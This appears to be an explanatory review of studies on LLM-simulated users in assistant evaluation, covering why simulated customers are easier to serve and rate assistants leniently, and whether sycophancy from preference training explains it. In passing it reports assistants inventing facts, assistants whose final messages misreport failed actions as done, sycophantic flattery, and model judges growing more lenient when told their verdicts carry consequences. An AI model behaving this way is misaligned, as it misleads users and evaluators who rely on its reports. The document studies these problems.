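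The main study was limited to people living in the United States, of whom 89% had English as their main language and two-thirds were White. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in other countries. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2% in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The difference between dialects within the United States was larger, with success rates of 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Neither comparison involved satisfaction ratings, so it is still unknown whether models are equally lenient compared with people elsewhere.

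The human results also come from a single assistant. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the work with five of the simulated users and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant. When ranked by how closely they resembled people, those five stayed in largely the same order, but no people talked to the new assistant.

### Why the specialised models fell below people

The four specialised models were the exception to the easy mode, because the assistant succeeded less often with them as customers than it did with people. One possible explanation is that they are more realistic and therefore more demanding. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, summarises work by Naous and colleagues that is consistent with this. They trained models on real users' messages and found that assistants performed substantially worse with them, which exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulated users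 had hidden.

Zhou and colleagues think their four models were simply poor at simulating users. The tasks require a customer to keep track of several goals and conditions, and these models had trouble following complex instructions. Some took the wrong role and opened the conversation by introducing themselves as a customer service agent. The models differed from people in other ways too. UserLM-8B, for example, gave a large number of identifiers, and it expressed certainty in 10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

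Later results favour this second explanation. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small general models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, that had not been trained to act as users. The assistant's success rate was 16.0 and 14.9 points lower with these models than with people, so a small model can evidently make the tasks harder without being realistic. With simulated users trained for the role, including two built on the same small models, the success rate was closer to the rate with people, and always within 10.3 points of it. If realism lowered success, training the small models to be realistic should have lowered the rate further.

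### The same test with models of late 2026

Simulated customers are still easier to serve than people, even when newer models play them. In October 2026, Phan and colleagues reported success rates between 82.4% and 84.4% with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as customers, and 63.6% with people. That gap may be overstated, because they describe the assistant as GPT-5.5, but 63.6% is exactly what people got with GPT-5.2 in the earlier study. If they reused that figure, some of the 19 to 21 point difference comes from a better assistant rather than easier customers.

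Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, kept GPT-5.2 as the assistant and reused 483 of the human conversations. They tried several ways of making models act more like people. The models playing the customer included GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. They found that existing methods did not reproduce how often, or in what ways, the assistant failed with people. The methods that sounded most human often ranked differently on outcomes.

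Neither group repeated the ratings. Phan and colleagues left out the survey because they had no human answers to compare with. The evidence that current models make the task easier is therefore more recent than the evidence that they rate the assistant too favourably. The closest update on ratings is the panel in *GAUGE*.

### When the customer and the benchmark disagree

Success so far has meant passing τ-bench's automatic test, which gives a conversation 1 if it meets two conditions and 0 otherwise. The shop's or airline's database must end up identical to the one correct outcome, and the assistant's messages must contain any facts the customer was meant to learn. If the customer should hear that a return is worth 54.04 dollars, that exact figure has to appear. The test needs a single correct outcome, so its designers, Yao and colleagues, rewrote each customer's instructions until they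 could find only one outcome that satisfied them.

Participants were about as likely to report success when the benchmark failed a conversation as when it passed one. The benchmark passed 63.6% of the 495 conversations. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the failed conversations (roughly 127 out of 180), and judged 33% of the passed ones to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

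Some of the disagreement over passes may come from refusals. If the rules forbid a refund, leaving the database alone is the correct outcome, so an assistant that refuses can pass even though the customer gets no refund. The assistant passed in 81% of the conversations where participants answered that policy had ruled the task out. The automatic test also misses some faults. Yao and colleagues point out that an assistant could break the shop's rules by processing a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, and still pass.

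Participants were not necessarily right about the 127. Some probably got an acceptable result that was not in the answer key, while others may have believed an assistant that told them everything was done. Later audits also found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and scoring, so some of the fails may be due to errors in the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues did not sort the conversations into these groups.

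The other ratings, for efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance, also had almost the same distribution for passes and fails. In *GAUGE*, panel members who only read the conversations did no better at telling them apart. Of the conversations they found satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of all the conversations they read. Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately cut one version of the assistant off after six steps. It never completed a task, yet its average satisfaction was 4.64 out of 7, compared with 4.15 for the normal version. Each of its messages was helpful enough, and the readers could not see the database to check whether the task had been completed.

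A model with better information did detect failures. Bodhwani and colleagues showed a model the customer's goal and the assistant's use of its tools, and asked it to judge as a supervisor would. Of the conversations it approved, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of the whole set. When a model saw only the messages and rated them as a shopper, 33% of the conversations it approved had failed.

Zhou and colleagues describe GPT-5.1's one negative result as the model underestimating task success, which treats the participants' answers as the truth. But participants reported success in most of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failed, so the model's slightly lower ratings may have been more accurate. This argument doesn't extend to the human-likeness ratings, because only the customer can report how human the assistant felt to them.

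## How an easier conversation raises the rating

A simulated user might rate its own conversation highly because it rates leniently, but the conversation may also have gone better than a person's.

Suppose two customers ask an assistant to plan a weekend in Lisbon. Anna gives her dates, budget and nut allergy in her first message, accepts the first itinerary and says thank you. Ben writes "weekend in lisbon, ideas?", rejects the hotel as too expensive and mentions his nut allergy only after the assistant has picked the restaurants. He then asks for a ferry timetable, which the assistant makes up. Anna may well give a 5 and Ben a 3. A company whose customers are mostly like Ben will therefore learn little from simulated users who behave like Anna.

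### Stating everything at the start

Assistants do much better when they get the whole task at once. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 language models the same tasks either as one complete instruction or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the details arrived in pieces. According to a follow-up study, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), this happens mainly because models guess the missing details, attempt a final answer too early, and are then confused by their own earlier answers. Deleting those answers from the transcript recovered part of the loss on maths problems.

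Simulated users often spare the assistant this difficulty. In customer-service conversations, *TRACER* (2026) found that 78% to 87% of the customers played by Gemini and Doubao models showed information overload, whereas real customers were terse and revealed details gradually. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports a similar pattern in general chat. GPT-5 tried to reconstruct the last message a real user had sent, and a judge model scored how much the real and reconstructed messages each resembled a user's writing. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94, with the largest difference in how they paced information.

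*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested how harder requests affect the rating. Nine assistants that operate a web browser each attempted 74 tasks, such as booking a stay or comparing products. In one version, the assistant received the benchmark's full instruction. In the others, a simulated user with a persona asked for the same thing in its own words, and could leave out requirements or add new ones. GPT-5.6-terra rated satisfaction from 1 to 5 in every version.

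With the full instruction, the assistants met 69% of the requirements and the average rating was 4.04. With personas, they met 44%, and average ratings ranged from 3.10 for older adults to 3.59 for experts in the subject. The four persona groups averaged 3.36, about 0.7 points (17% of the scale) lower than with the full instruction.

Worse results explain only part of that drop. Among runs where the assistant met every requirement, the simulated user gave the top rating in 84.1% of those with the full instruction and no persona, but only 62.7% of those with a persona. The personas may have been harder to please, and some had extra wishes that the benchmark didn't check.

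Details the user left out were also only a small part of the difficulty. Li and colleagues examined 1,230 runs in which an assistant scored lower with a persona than with the full instruction. In 17.1% of them, the assistant missed only requirements the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, it tried to do something the user had asked for and got it wrong. Requiring one of the assistants, GPT-6 Astra, to ask a question before starting did not improve its results with personas.

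### Accepting the plan

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of how people and simulated users treat an assistant. It compares 2,124 planning conversations from 146 people with 1,856 from simulated users, who had 85 different profiles. The users asked for help with planning a trip, cooking a meal, choosing a present or learning a skill. GPT models played all the simulated users.

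| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with positive feedback only | 99.6% | 25.1% |
| Conversations with no feedback | 0.3% | 71.7% |
| Conversations with a promise to follow the advice | 95.6% | 13.6% |
| Conversations with a polite tone | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Average number of turns | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Average length of the user's messages, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 178 | 37 |

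GPT-4o classified the feedback, promises and tone. Wang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and agreed with its classifications at least 97% of the time for each of the three.

Only 3.3% of people's conversations contained any negative feedback, and in most they just moved on to the next question. Yet in the survey afterwards, about a third of the people gave less than full marks for the level of detail. Someone who had read only the conversations could easily have missed this dissatisfaction.

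The difference in length is harder to interpret. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same human conversations and describes the instructions in more detail. The researchers encouraged participants to add requirements, ask follow-up questions and not stop after one or two turns. Without this encouragement, people might have had shorter conversations.

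Some simulated users give way less easily than others. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examined how users respond when an assistant challenges a position they have stated. The main GPT-based simulated user's rate of pushback changed far less than real users' did, and it tended to restate its request instead. Another GPT model and two Claude models behaved more like real users.

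### Asking questions the assistant can't answer

People's questions were generally more specific than those of simulated users and more closely tied to what the assistant had just said. They asked for, say, a particular weather forecast or the web address of a course, and the assistant sometimes made up an answer. Wang and colleagues found significantly more reports of false statements in the human conversations. An assistant that is asked for fewer specific facts has fewer chances to make them up, so an undemanding conversation can also earn a better rating in this way.

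Wang and colleagues' experiment does not test their conclusion that people are more likely than simulated users to notice false statements. Participants flagged the false statements in their own conversations, but third parties flagged those in the simulated conversations, and nobody asked the simulated users what they had noticed.

Li and colleagues looked at 205 runs in which the assistant had failed to carry out an action, leaving out those where the user had asked it to stop early. Simulated users gave an average rating of 3.47 when the assistant's final message misreported the outcome and 3.13 when it did not. Across all 800 failed action runs with personas, the simulated users believed the task was done in 56% of runs before they saw what had changed on the website and in 27% afterwards. A person reading the same message might have believed it too, but the study had no human users to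 compare with.

### Splitting the gap in the planning study

Wang and colleagues collected three satisfaction scores, each from 0 to 2. The detail score reflects how complete the answers were, practical utility how feasible the plan was, and diversity how many alternatives the assistant offered. People and simulated users each scored their own conversations. Third parties also scored the simulated users' conversations, which makes it possible to split the satisfaction gap into two parts. For detail:

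$$\underbrace{1.997 - 1.651}_{\text{gap: } 0.346} = \underbrace{(1.997 - 1.873)}_{\text{rating part: } 0.124} + \underbrace{(1.873 - 1.651)}_{\text{remainder: } 0.222}$$

Simulated users rated their own conversations 1.997, third parties rated the same conversations 1.873, and people rated their own conversations 1.651. The 0.124 difference between the first two ratings is leniency. The remaining 0.222 includes any benefit from an easier conversation, along with everything else that differed between simulated users and people.

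| | Simulated self-report | Third-party rating | Human self-report | Gap | Rating part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 1.997 | 1.873 | 1.651 | +0.346 | +0.124 | +0.222 |
| Practical utility | 1.997 | 1.820 | 1.573 | +0.424 | +0.177 | +0.247 |
| Diversity | 1.908 | 1.614 | 1.661 | +0.247 | +0.294 | −0.047 |

The remainder makes up 64% of the gap for detail and 58% for practical utility. It is slightly negative for diversity, because third parties scored the simulated users' conversations a little lower than people scored their own.

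The negative figure comes entirely from the recipe conversations. Third parties gave these an average of only 0.653 for diversity, and gave 52% of them a zero, the score for a single option. The simulated users gave the same conversations 1.588, and people gave their own recipe conversations 1.694. Without recipes, the remainder for diversity would be about +0.19, close to the other two. Wang and colleagues suggest that simulated users are more willing to accept a single solution. If so, being easy to please can also make the result worse, because a user who accepts the first menu doesn't see any others. However, the simulated users had only four recipe tasks, so the low scores may be due to the tasks themselves.

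The recipe scores also show that simulated users didn't give full marks regardless of what happened. Their average diversity score was at least 1.97 in each of the other three scenarios. For recipes, it fell by about 0.4 points, while the third-party score fell by about 1.2.

The short scale probably makes the rating part look too small. Simulated users gave the maximum score of 2 for detail in 99.7% of conversations. Third parties gave an average of 1.873, so the rating part could be at most 0.127, and it was 0.124. On a ten-point scale, simulated users might have exceeded the third-party ratings by a larger share of the scale.

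### Why the remainder is not just the conversation

Simulated users always talked to a GPT model, while people talked to GPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek models. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between assistants on seven measures of people's conversations, but satisfaction was not one of them. The assistants also gave people longer replies, at 1,308 tokens per turn compared with 496 for simulated users. People still gave lower scores for detail than simulated users did.

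The tasks also differed, with people working on 79 and simulated users on 22. If the 22 were easier to plan for, the remainder would be positive even if both groups behaved the same way.

A larger problem is that the remainder comes from comparing third parties' scores with participants' scores. If third parties would have scored the human conversations 0.1 points higher for detail than the participants did, the change of rater would account for 0.1 of the 0.222, leaving 0.122 for the conversations, tasks and assistants. If they would have scored them 0.222 points higher, the change of rater would account for the whole remainder. Wang and colleagues did not collect third-party satisfaction scores for the human conversations, so the size of this correction is unknown.

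Other studies show that third parties and participants often disagree. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) had outside readers rate chatbot conversations that the human participants had already rated. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.32. GPT-4's ratings matched the participants' better, with a rank correlation of 0.58. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), users' ratings matched those of the minority of third-party raters in about a third of conversations.

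Averaging over nearly 2,000 conversations largely cancels out individual disagreements, but not a consistent tendency to score higher or lower than participants. A correlation can't reveal such a tendency.

Third parties may have scored the simulated users' conversations too high. Nearly all of them contained praise, and most contained a promise to follow the advice. A reader who sees "this is perfect, I'll do that" may conclude that the plan was good. Part of the remainder might then reflect how satisfied the simulated user sounded.

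In the same study, GPT-4o judged the usefulness of the assistant's suggestions in both the simulated and the human conversations, so this comparison avoids the change of rater. It rated the suggestions high for meeting the user's needs in 99.5% of simulated conversations and 98.5% of human ones, and high for being easy to act on in 95.5% and 96.3%. This suggests that the simulated users did not get much better advice. But a judge that gives almost everything the top mark could easily miss a real difference, so the result weakens the case that easier conversations raise ratings but does not rule it out.

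### An experiment that would separate the parts

The solution is to have the same human and model readers rate both the conversations held by people and those held by simulated users. Participants can rate only their own conversations, so the complete design produces six averages. The invented figures below continue the example of Ruth's kettle, where simulated users gave an average rating of 4.0 and people gave 3.0.

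| Rater | People's conversations | Simulated users' conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Human readers | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Model readers | 3.7 | 3.9 |

When human readers do the rating, the easier conversation adds 0.4 points (3.6 − 3.2). The remaining 0.6 comes from differences between raters. Human readers rate people's conversations 0.2 higher than the participants do, model readers rate the simulated conversations 0.3 higher than human readers do, and the simulated users rate them 0.1 higher than model readers do.

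The size of the conversation effect depends partly on whether the reader is a person or a model. Model readers' ratings of the two kinds of conversation differ by only 0.2, because in this example the models rate people's conversations especially leniently. Researchers should therefore report the effect for both types of reader.

For a fair comparison, people and simulated users need the same tasks, assistants and instructions about when to stop. Readers should not be told whether a person or a simulated user held each conversation, though they may often guess. *TRACER* found that between 94% and 99% of the output from Gemini and Doubao models lacked human imperfections such as typos and unfinished sentences. Each conversation also needs several readers, because a single reader's rating is unreliable. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026)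 reported a reliability for satisfaction ratings of 0.30 for a single reader and 0.69 for pooled ratings, where 1 would be perfect.

Wang and colleagues have three of the six averages for each satisfaction score. The most useful addition would be third-party ratings of the human conversations they already have. The remainder would then no longer include the change of rater, though it would still include the differences in tasks and assistants.

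Other studies cover different parts of the table. Zhou and colleagues report participants' and models' ratings of people's conversations, and Bodhwani and colleagues report human and model readers' ratings of simulated ones. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) had simulated users rate the 909 human conversations that Dou and colleagues had collected, but it reports correlations, which don't measure leniency. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), nine people read simulated conversations in the role of the user to check whether the simulated user had stopped where a person would.

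Dou and colleagues come close to measuring the conversation effect. They had a model rate simulated users' conversations and compared those ratings with people's ratings of their own conversations. However, they rescaled each person's ratings to a common average so that strict and generous raters would count equally. This helps when ranking assistants, but it removes the difference in level that makes up the satisfaction gap.

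*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) uses one model to label both real and simulated sales conversations, on the reasoning that its errors will cancel out in the comparison. It then repeats the analysis with a model from another family. The errors cancel only if the model makes the same errors on both kinds of conversation. In the kettle example they would not, because the model readers give higher ratings than the human readers by 0.5 points on people's conversations and by 0.3 points on simulated ones.

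## Sycophancy and trained agreeableness as a cause

Simulated users thank the assistant, accept its plans and then rate it leniently. All three habits could arise because developers train language models to be agreeable and the models stay agreeable when they play customers. There is good evidence that this training makes models less like people. The evidence that it raises satisfaction ratings is much weaker, because most of the relevant experiments didn't measure those ratings.

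### From people's preferences to a simulated user's score

A language model begins as a base model, which has only learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In preference training, a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that the second model gives its answers high scores. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

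Training models on human preferences encourages sycophancy when people prefer agreeable answers, as they often do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic responses raised people's ratings of response quality by 0.63 points and their likelihood of returning by 0.82, from baselines of about 4.9 and 4.2. According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching a user's beliefs were more likely to win preference comparisons, and that training towards predicted preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become excessively flattering.

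It is less certain how much of a model's sycophancy comes from preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence as mostly observational, with several possible causes not yet separated. However, Kirk and colleagues' PRISM-X experiments (2026) found that preference tuning raised sycophancy.

For sycophancy to affect the ratings, the model must also stay agreeable when it plays the user. A prompt to play Ruth doesn't undo the model's training. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) set up 2,000 exchanges in which a user asks a question, such as who sang a particular song, and the assistant says it isn't sure and suggests another topic. GPT-4o, playing the user, stuck to the original question 71% of the time. UserLM-8B, which they had trained on real users' messages, did so 95% of the time. Naous and colleagues suspect that sycophancy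 explains the difference. The same tendency would lead a model playing Ruth to accept a new kettle after asking for a refund, and then perhaps to give the assistant a 4 for its help.

### Who is being pleased

During the conversation, a simulated user's sycophancy could be directed at the assistant. The assistant's messages usually appear where the model normally receives messages from its own user, so a habit of pleasing that user might transfer to the assistant. But the assistant never sees the survey, so any sycophancy in the ratings is more likely directed at the survey's author, who may have built the assistant and be hoping for a high score.

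In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) distinguish between trying to please a particular user (sycophancy) and giving the answers that society in general approves of (socially desirable responding).

Favourable ratings may also come from an assistant's usual way of writing rather than from an attempt to please. The model may write politely, constructively and in complete sentences because it learned to write that way. Naous and colleagues found clear signs that models keep this assistant behaviour when they play users. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant is unsure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided answering its own question only 39% of the time, compared with 94% for UserLM-8B. Answering is normal behaviour for an assistant that has been asked a question,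 and it doesn't flatter anyone.

If an agent rates tasks favourably to please its audience, its ratings should change when the audience wants something different, but if it is carrying over an agreeable manner from training, they should stay much the same for any audience.

### Do models say yes to everything?

The simplest form of agreeableness in a survey is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect in people. If preference training taught models to agree in general, their effect should be at least as large.

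Early results did not support this explanation. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* and found that the models generally failed to reproduce people's response biases, particularly after RLHF. Only 176 of their questions concerned acquiescence, so Braun ran a larger test on five post-trained models, using tasks based on legal texts. Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards answering "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing.

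Braun's published counts suggest that four of the models lean towards "yes". Each of the 3,394 English items appears once as "do you agree" and once as "do you disagree", so a consistent respondent would answer "yes" to half of the questions. Those four models answered "yes" between 60% and 65% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time. Braun gets the opposite result by comparing how often a model answered "no" to the "disagree" question with how often it chose the second option in a neutral version. But "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first option.

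*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models are strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no", and that current models still have such biases. Mixing positively and negatively worded survey items would show whether a particular simulated user is biased either way.

### Do they try to look good?

There is stronger evidence that models give socially desirable answers. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire, varying how many questions they asked at a time. When GPT-4 got 20 questions at once instead of one, its answers described someone more outgoing, conscientious, open and agreeable, and less neurotic. The average shift was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.2 times the standard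 deviation of people's scores.

Salecha and colleagues think the model recognised that it was taking a personality test. Telling it so had about the same effect as asking five questions at once. Rewording the items so that agreement counted against the trait roughly halved the bias, so a tendency to agree could account for some of the bias, but not all.

Those models date from early 2024 or before. Okada and colleagues tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking them to answer as various personas, either honestly or in a way that would make a very good impression. On an ordinary rating scale, every model's answers moved in the desirable direction on all five personality traits when it was told to make a good impression. When the models had to choose between two equally flattering statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant. This shows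 how easily a respondent can look good on a rating scale, but it doesn't measure how often models do so without being told to.

It is also unclear how far this applies to satisfaction surveys. On a personality test, people describe themselves, and most can see which answers are flattering. The flattering answer is less obvious when they rate somebody else's work, because a high score might seem kind, but careful criticism can also make a good impression.

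### The climate experiment

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) is closer to a simulated user's situation, because participants talked to a chatbot before answering the survey. The chatbot tried to persuade them to live in a more environmentally friendly way. The study included about 1,200 people, a digital twin of each person, and another 1,200 simulated participants with invented profiles. Some participants in each group read a fixed text instead of chatting.

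The table shows how far answers moved between the before and after surveys, as a share of the scale's maximum. The figures for intentions and climate policy come from an unpersonalised version of the chat.

| | People | Digital twins | Invented profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to act more sustainably | +0.7% | +10.7% | +18.7% |
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7% | +13.9% | +24.6% |
| Support for climate policy | +1.4% | +5.0% | +10.1% |

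The chatbot barely changed people's responses, but it shifted those of their simulated twins a good deal in the direction it was promoting. The twins also reported using less single-use plastic after the chat than before it, although a short chat gives nobody time to change their habits. People's own reports hardly changed. Doudkin and colleagues see this pattern as a possible sign of social-desirability bias.

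The experiment can't show whether the twins were trying to please the chatbot or the survey's author, because the same answers would have served both purposes. It also doesn't prove that they were trying to please anyone. A twin has only a short profile in place of a person's years of settled opinions, so the chatbot's arguments may be the most detailed material on climate change in its prompt. The better-informed twins moved less than the participants with invented profiles, which fits this explanation.

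A simulated customer may be equally easy to persuade that it has received good service. If so, an assistant's cheerful claim, such as "I've sorted that out for you!", could inflate its satisfaction rating.

### Base models and the assistants made from them

If post-training causes the inflated ratings, base models should inflate them less. Several large comparisons find that base models predict what people do better than post-trained models do, although none of them measured satisfaction.

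Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how much probability each model gave to the answers people had chosen in experiments with 208,021 participants. Post-trained models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. The effect was small (a Cohen's d of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions), but it has grown in newer models, from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Adding a description of the individual participant made almost no difference, which is a problem for using models as "digital twins" of particular people.

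A model further trained on data from psychology experiments predicted people better, even on new tasks. The problem therefore seems to be training a model to be a good assistant, rather than post-training in general.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that base models predict people's decisions better than post-trained models in some situations but not others. They compared 120 pairs of models on games such as bargaining and price negotiation. In games with several rounds, the base model made the better predictions in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained models usually predicted better in one-off games, choices between lotteries and the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-trained models predict the behaviour people approve of, which is less accurate once the players have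 a history and start to retaliate. Telling the models to be selfish or emotional did not close the gap.

A customer-service conversation also builds a history. If the same pattern holds there, a post-trained model might predict Ruth's opening mood quite well but miss how annoyed she is when the assistant asks for her order number a third time.

People often rate the same assistant differently even when they use it for similar tasks, and this may also favour base models. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models were generally more accurate than instruction-tuned models on questions that divided people, and less accurate on questions where people agreed.

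Naous and colleagues trained models specifically to act as users, and got better results by starting from a base model than from one already trained as an assistant. They also report that better assistants make worse simulated users, but their figures show only that better assistants aren't reliably better or worse in that role. In each of two pairs of assistants, the larger model did better on three of six measures, and some of those differences were tiny. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at sticking to the original question (71% against 89%), while the larger of two Llama models did better than the smaller one (78% against 55%).

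All of these studies measure how closely a model matches people, and a model can miss in either direction. One that rated every assistant too harshly would also predict people badly. To find out whether post-training raises satisfaction ratings, researchers could give a base model and its post-trained version the same transcripts and survey, and read off the probability $p(k)$ that each assigns to every answer $k$ from 1 to 5. Shapira and colleagues used this method for decisions in games. The expected rating is

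$$\hat{r} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} p(k)}$$

Suppose the base model's expected rating for Ruth's conversation is 3.1, the post-trained model's is 3.8, and people like Ruth give an average rating of 3.0. Post-training would then account for 0.7 of the 0.8-point gap. If both models' expected ratings were 3.8, post-training would not be the cause.

### Simulated users do push back

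*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* is the most direct test of whether simulated users rarely argue, as sycophantic customers should. Most of them argued more than people did.

The study uses real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant challenged or endorsed something the user had said. It compares the user's next message with messages that models wrote in the user's place. The table shows how often the next message disputed what the assistant had said, excluding users who did not reply. The Claude models wrote replies for only about 200 of the conversations, in which the real users disputed about 21% of challenges and about 9% of endorsements.

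| | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Only Haiku was more agreeable than people. GPT-6 Luna, the study's main simulated user, pushed back just as often when the assistant had agreed with it as when it hadn't. Luna's objections depended more on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim, Luna objected 16% of the time if another model judged the claim correct and 58% of the time if that model judged it incorrect. Real users objected 7% and 12% of the time, respectively.

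In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument. Luna, playing the same user, abandoned the user's position and explained why it was wrong, as a good assistant would.

Sycophancy doesn't easily explain this, but a manner carried over from assistant training explains it very well. Developers train assistants to correct mistakes as well as to be polite, and the simulated user seems to do both. Showing Luna real users' replies to similar messages brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but the rate still didn't depend on whether the assistant had agreed or disagreed.

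The result may not carry over to customer service. Many of these disputes were about facts or how the assistant had handled a request. A model can check a claim about black holes against what it learned in training, but it has no such knowledge of whether a shop's reply was irritating. A simulated user could therefore correct the assistant's errors about physics and still be too forgiving about its service, which would be consistent with the mild language Zhou and colleagues found in their customer-service conversations.

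### What the account predicts about ratings

Some evidence supports a weak version of the sycophancy account, in which scores fall too little when the service gets worse. In the planning study by Wang and colleagues, simulated users marked down the recipe conversations for offering too few alternatives, but only a third as much as outside readers did. The strongest version, which predicts high scores for good and bad service alike, is wrong, because in *GAUGE* a model's ratings put conversations in much the same order as a human panel's did.

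No one has yet tested the predictions that base models would give less inflated ratings and that ratings depend on who will read them. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It found that models judging the safety and quality of other models' answers were generally more lenient when told that their verdicts would have consequences for the model being judged.

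A similar experiment with simulated users would be easy to run. Researchers could give a model the same transcript several times, each time saying that the rating will go to a different reader: the company that built the assistant, a competitor hoping to see it fail, or a consumer group that wants an accurate score. If the rating rises for the company and falls for the competitor, the model is adjusting it to suit the reader. If the rating stays at 4 throughout, the cause is more likely to be agreeableness carried over from assistant training or a habit of choosing 4.

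### Why an agreeable rater would not praise everything

The main objection to this account is that general agreeableness should raise every rating, but some ratings are lower than people's. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness much higher than people did, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete. In the Rufus experiment, the twins rated their chosen products about half a point lower than people did.

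The best reply is that agreeableness is directed at someone and yields to facts. Training rewards models for being accurate as well as pleasant, so a model would rate generously mainly where the transcript can't be used to prove it wrong, as with human-likeness. In the product ratings, a digital twin that praises its own choice of jacket isn't obviously flattering anyone.

Sycophancy explains the task completion ratings fairly well, but the shopping experiment less well. Rufus had helped to find the products, so praising them would also have complimented Rufus. But if the twins were trying to please Rufus, they should also have scored it higher than people did when they rated it directly, and their scores for helpfulness, enjoyment and trust did not differ significantly from people's. Only their written comments were clearly warmer.

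Trained agreeableness explains what simulated users write, such as thanks, promises to follow advice and glowing comments, better than it explains their ratings. To explain the ratings as well, supporters of this account would need to say in advance which survey questions involve someone the model could flatter. Otherwise the account fits any result, because high scores can be attributed to sycophancy and low ones to the facts.

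## What changes when nothing is at stake

If the shop refuses Ruth's refund, she loses what she paid for the kettle and still doesn't have one that works. A model playing Ruth has no money or kettle to lose, so it might rate the experience more favourably than she would, even if it had no tendency to flatter.

"Stakes" here can mean the consequences of a task, such as money spent or a need left unmet, or the time, effort and irritation involved in doing it. The people and models that rate assistants differ in which of these affect them.

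| | Consequences of the result | Costs during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Real customer | Yes | Yes |
| Person paid to play a customer | Usually none | Yes |
| Person who only reads the conversation | None | Only the effort of reading |
| Simulated user | None | None |

Whether a model could feel irritation is an open question, but a long conversation doesn't keep it from anything else it had planned to do, and the developer pays for the extra computing.

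### Two groups who were both pretending

Most studies, including the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues and the Rufus experiment, compare simulated users with people who were also role-playing. Neither the people nor the models faced consequences, so the lack of consequences alone cannot explain why their ratings differed. It could still add to the gap between simulated users and real customers, which these studies did not measure.

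The effort and irritation people feel during the task are a more plausible explanation. A participant who has to type an order number for the third time may rate the assistant lower for it. This would fit GPT-5.1's ratings, which were higher than people's for overall performance but not for task completion. Irritation should affect how people judge the service more than whether they think the refund went through.

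However, this can't be the whole explanation, because the model in *GAUGE* was more lenient than people who had only read the conversations.

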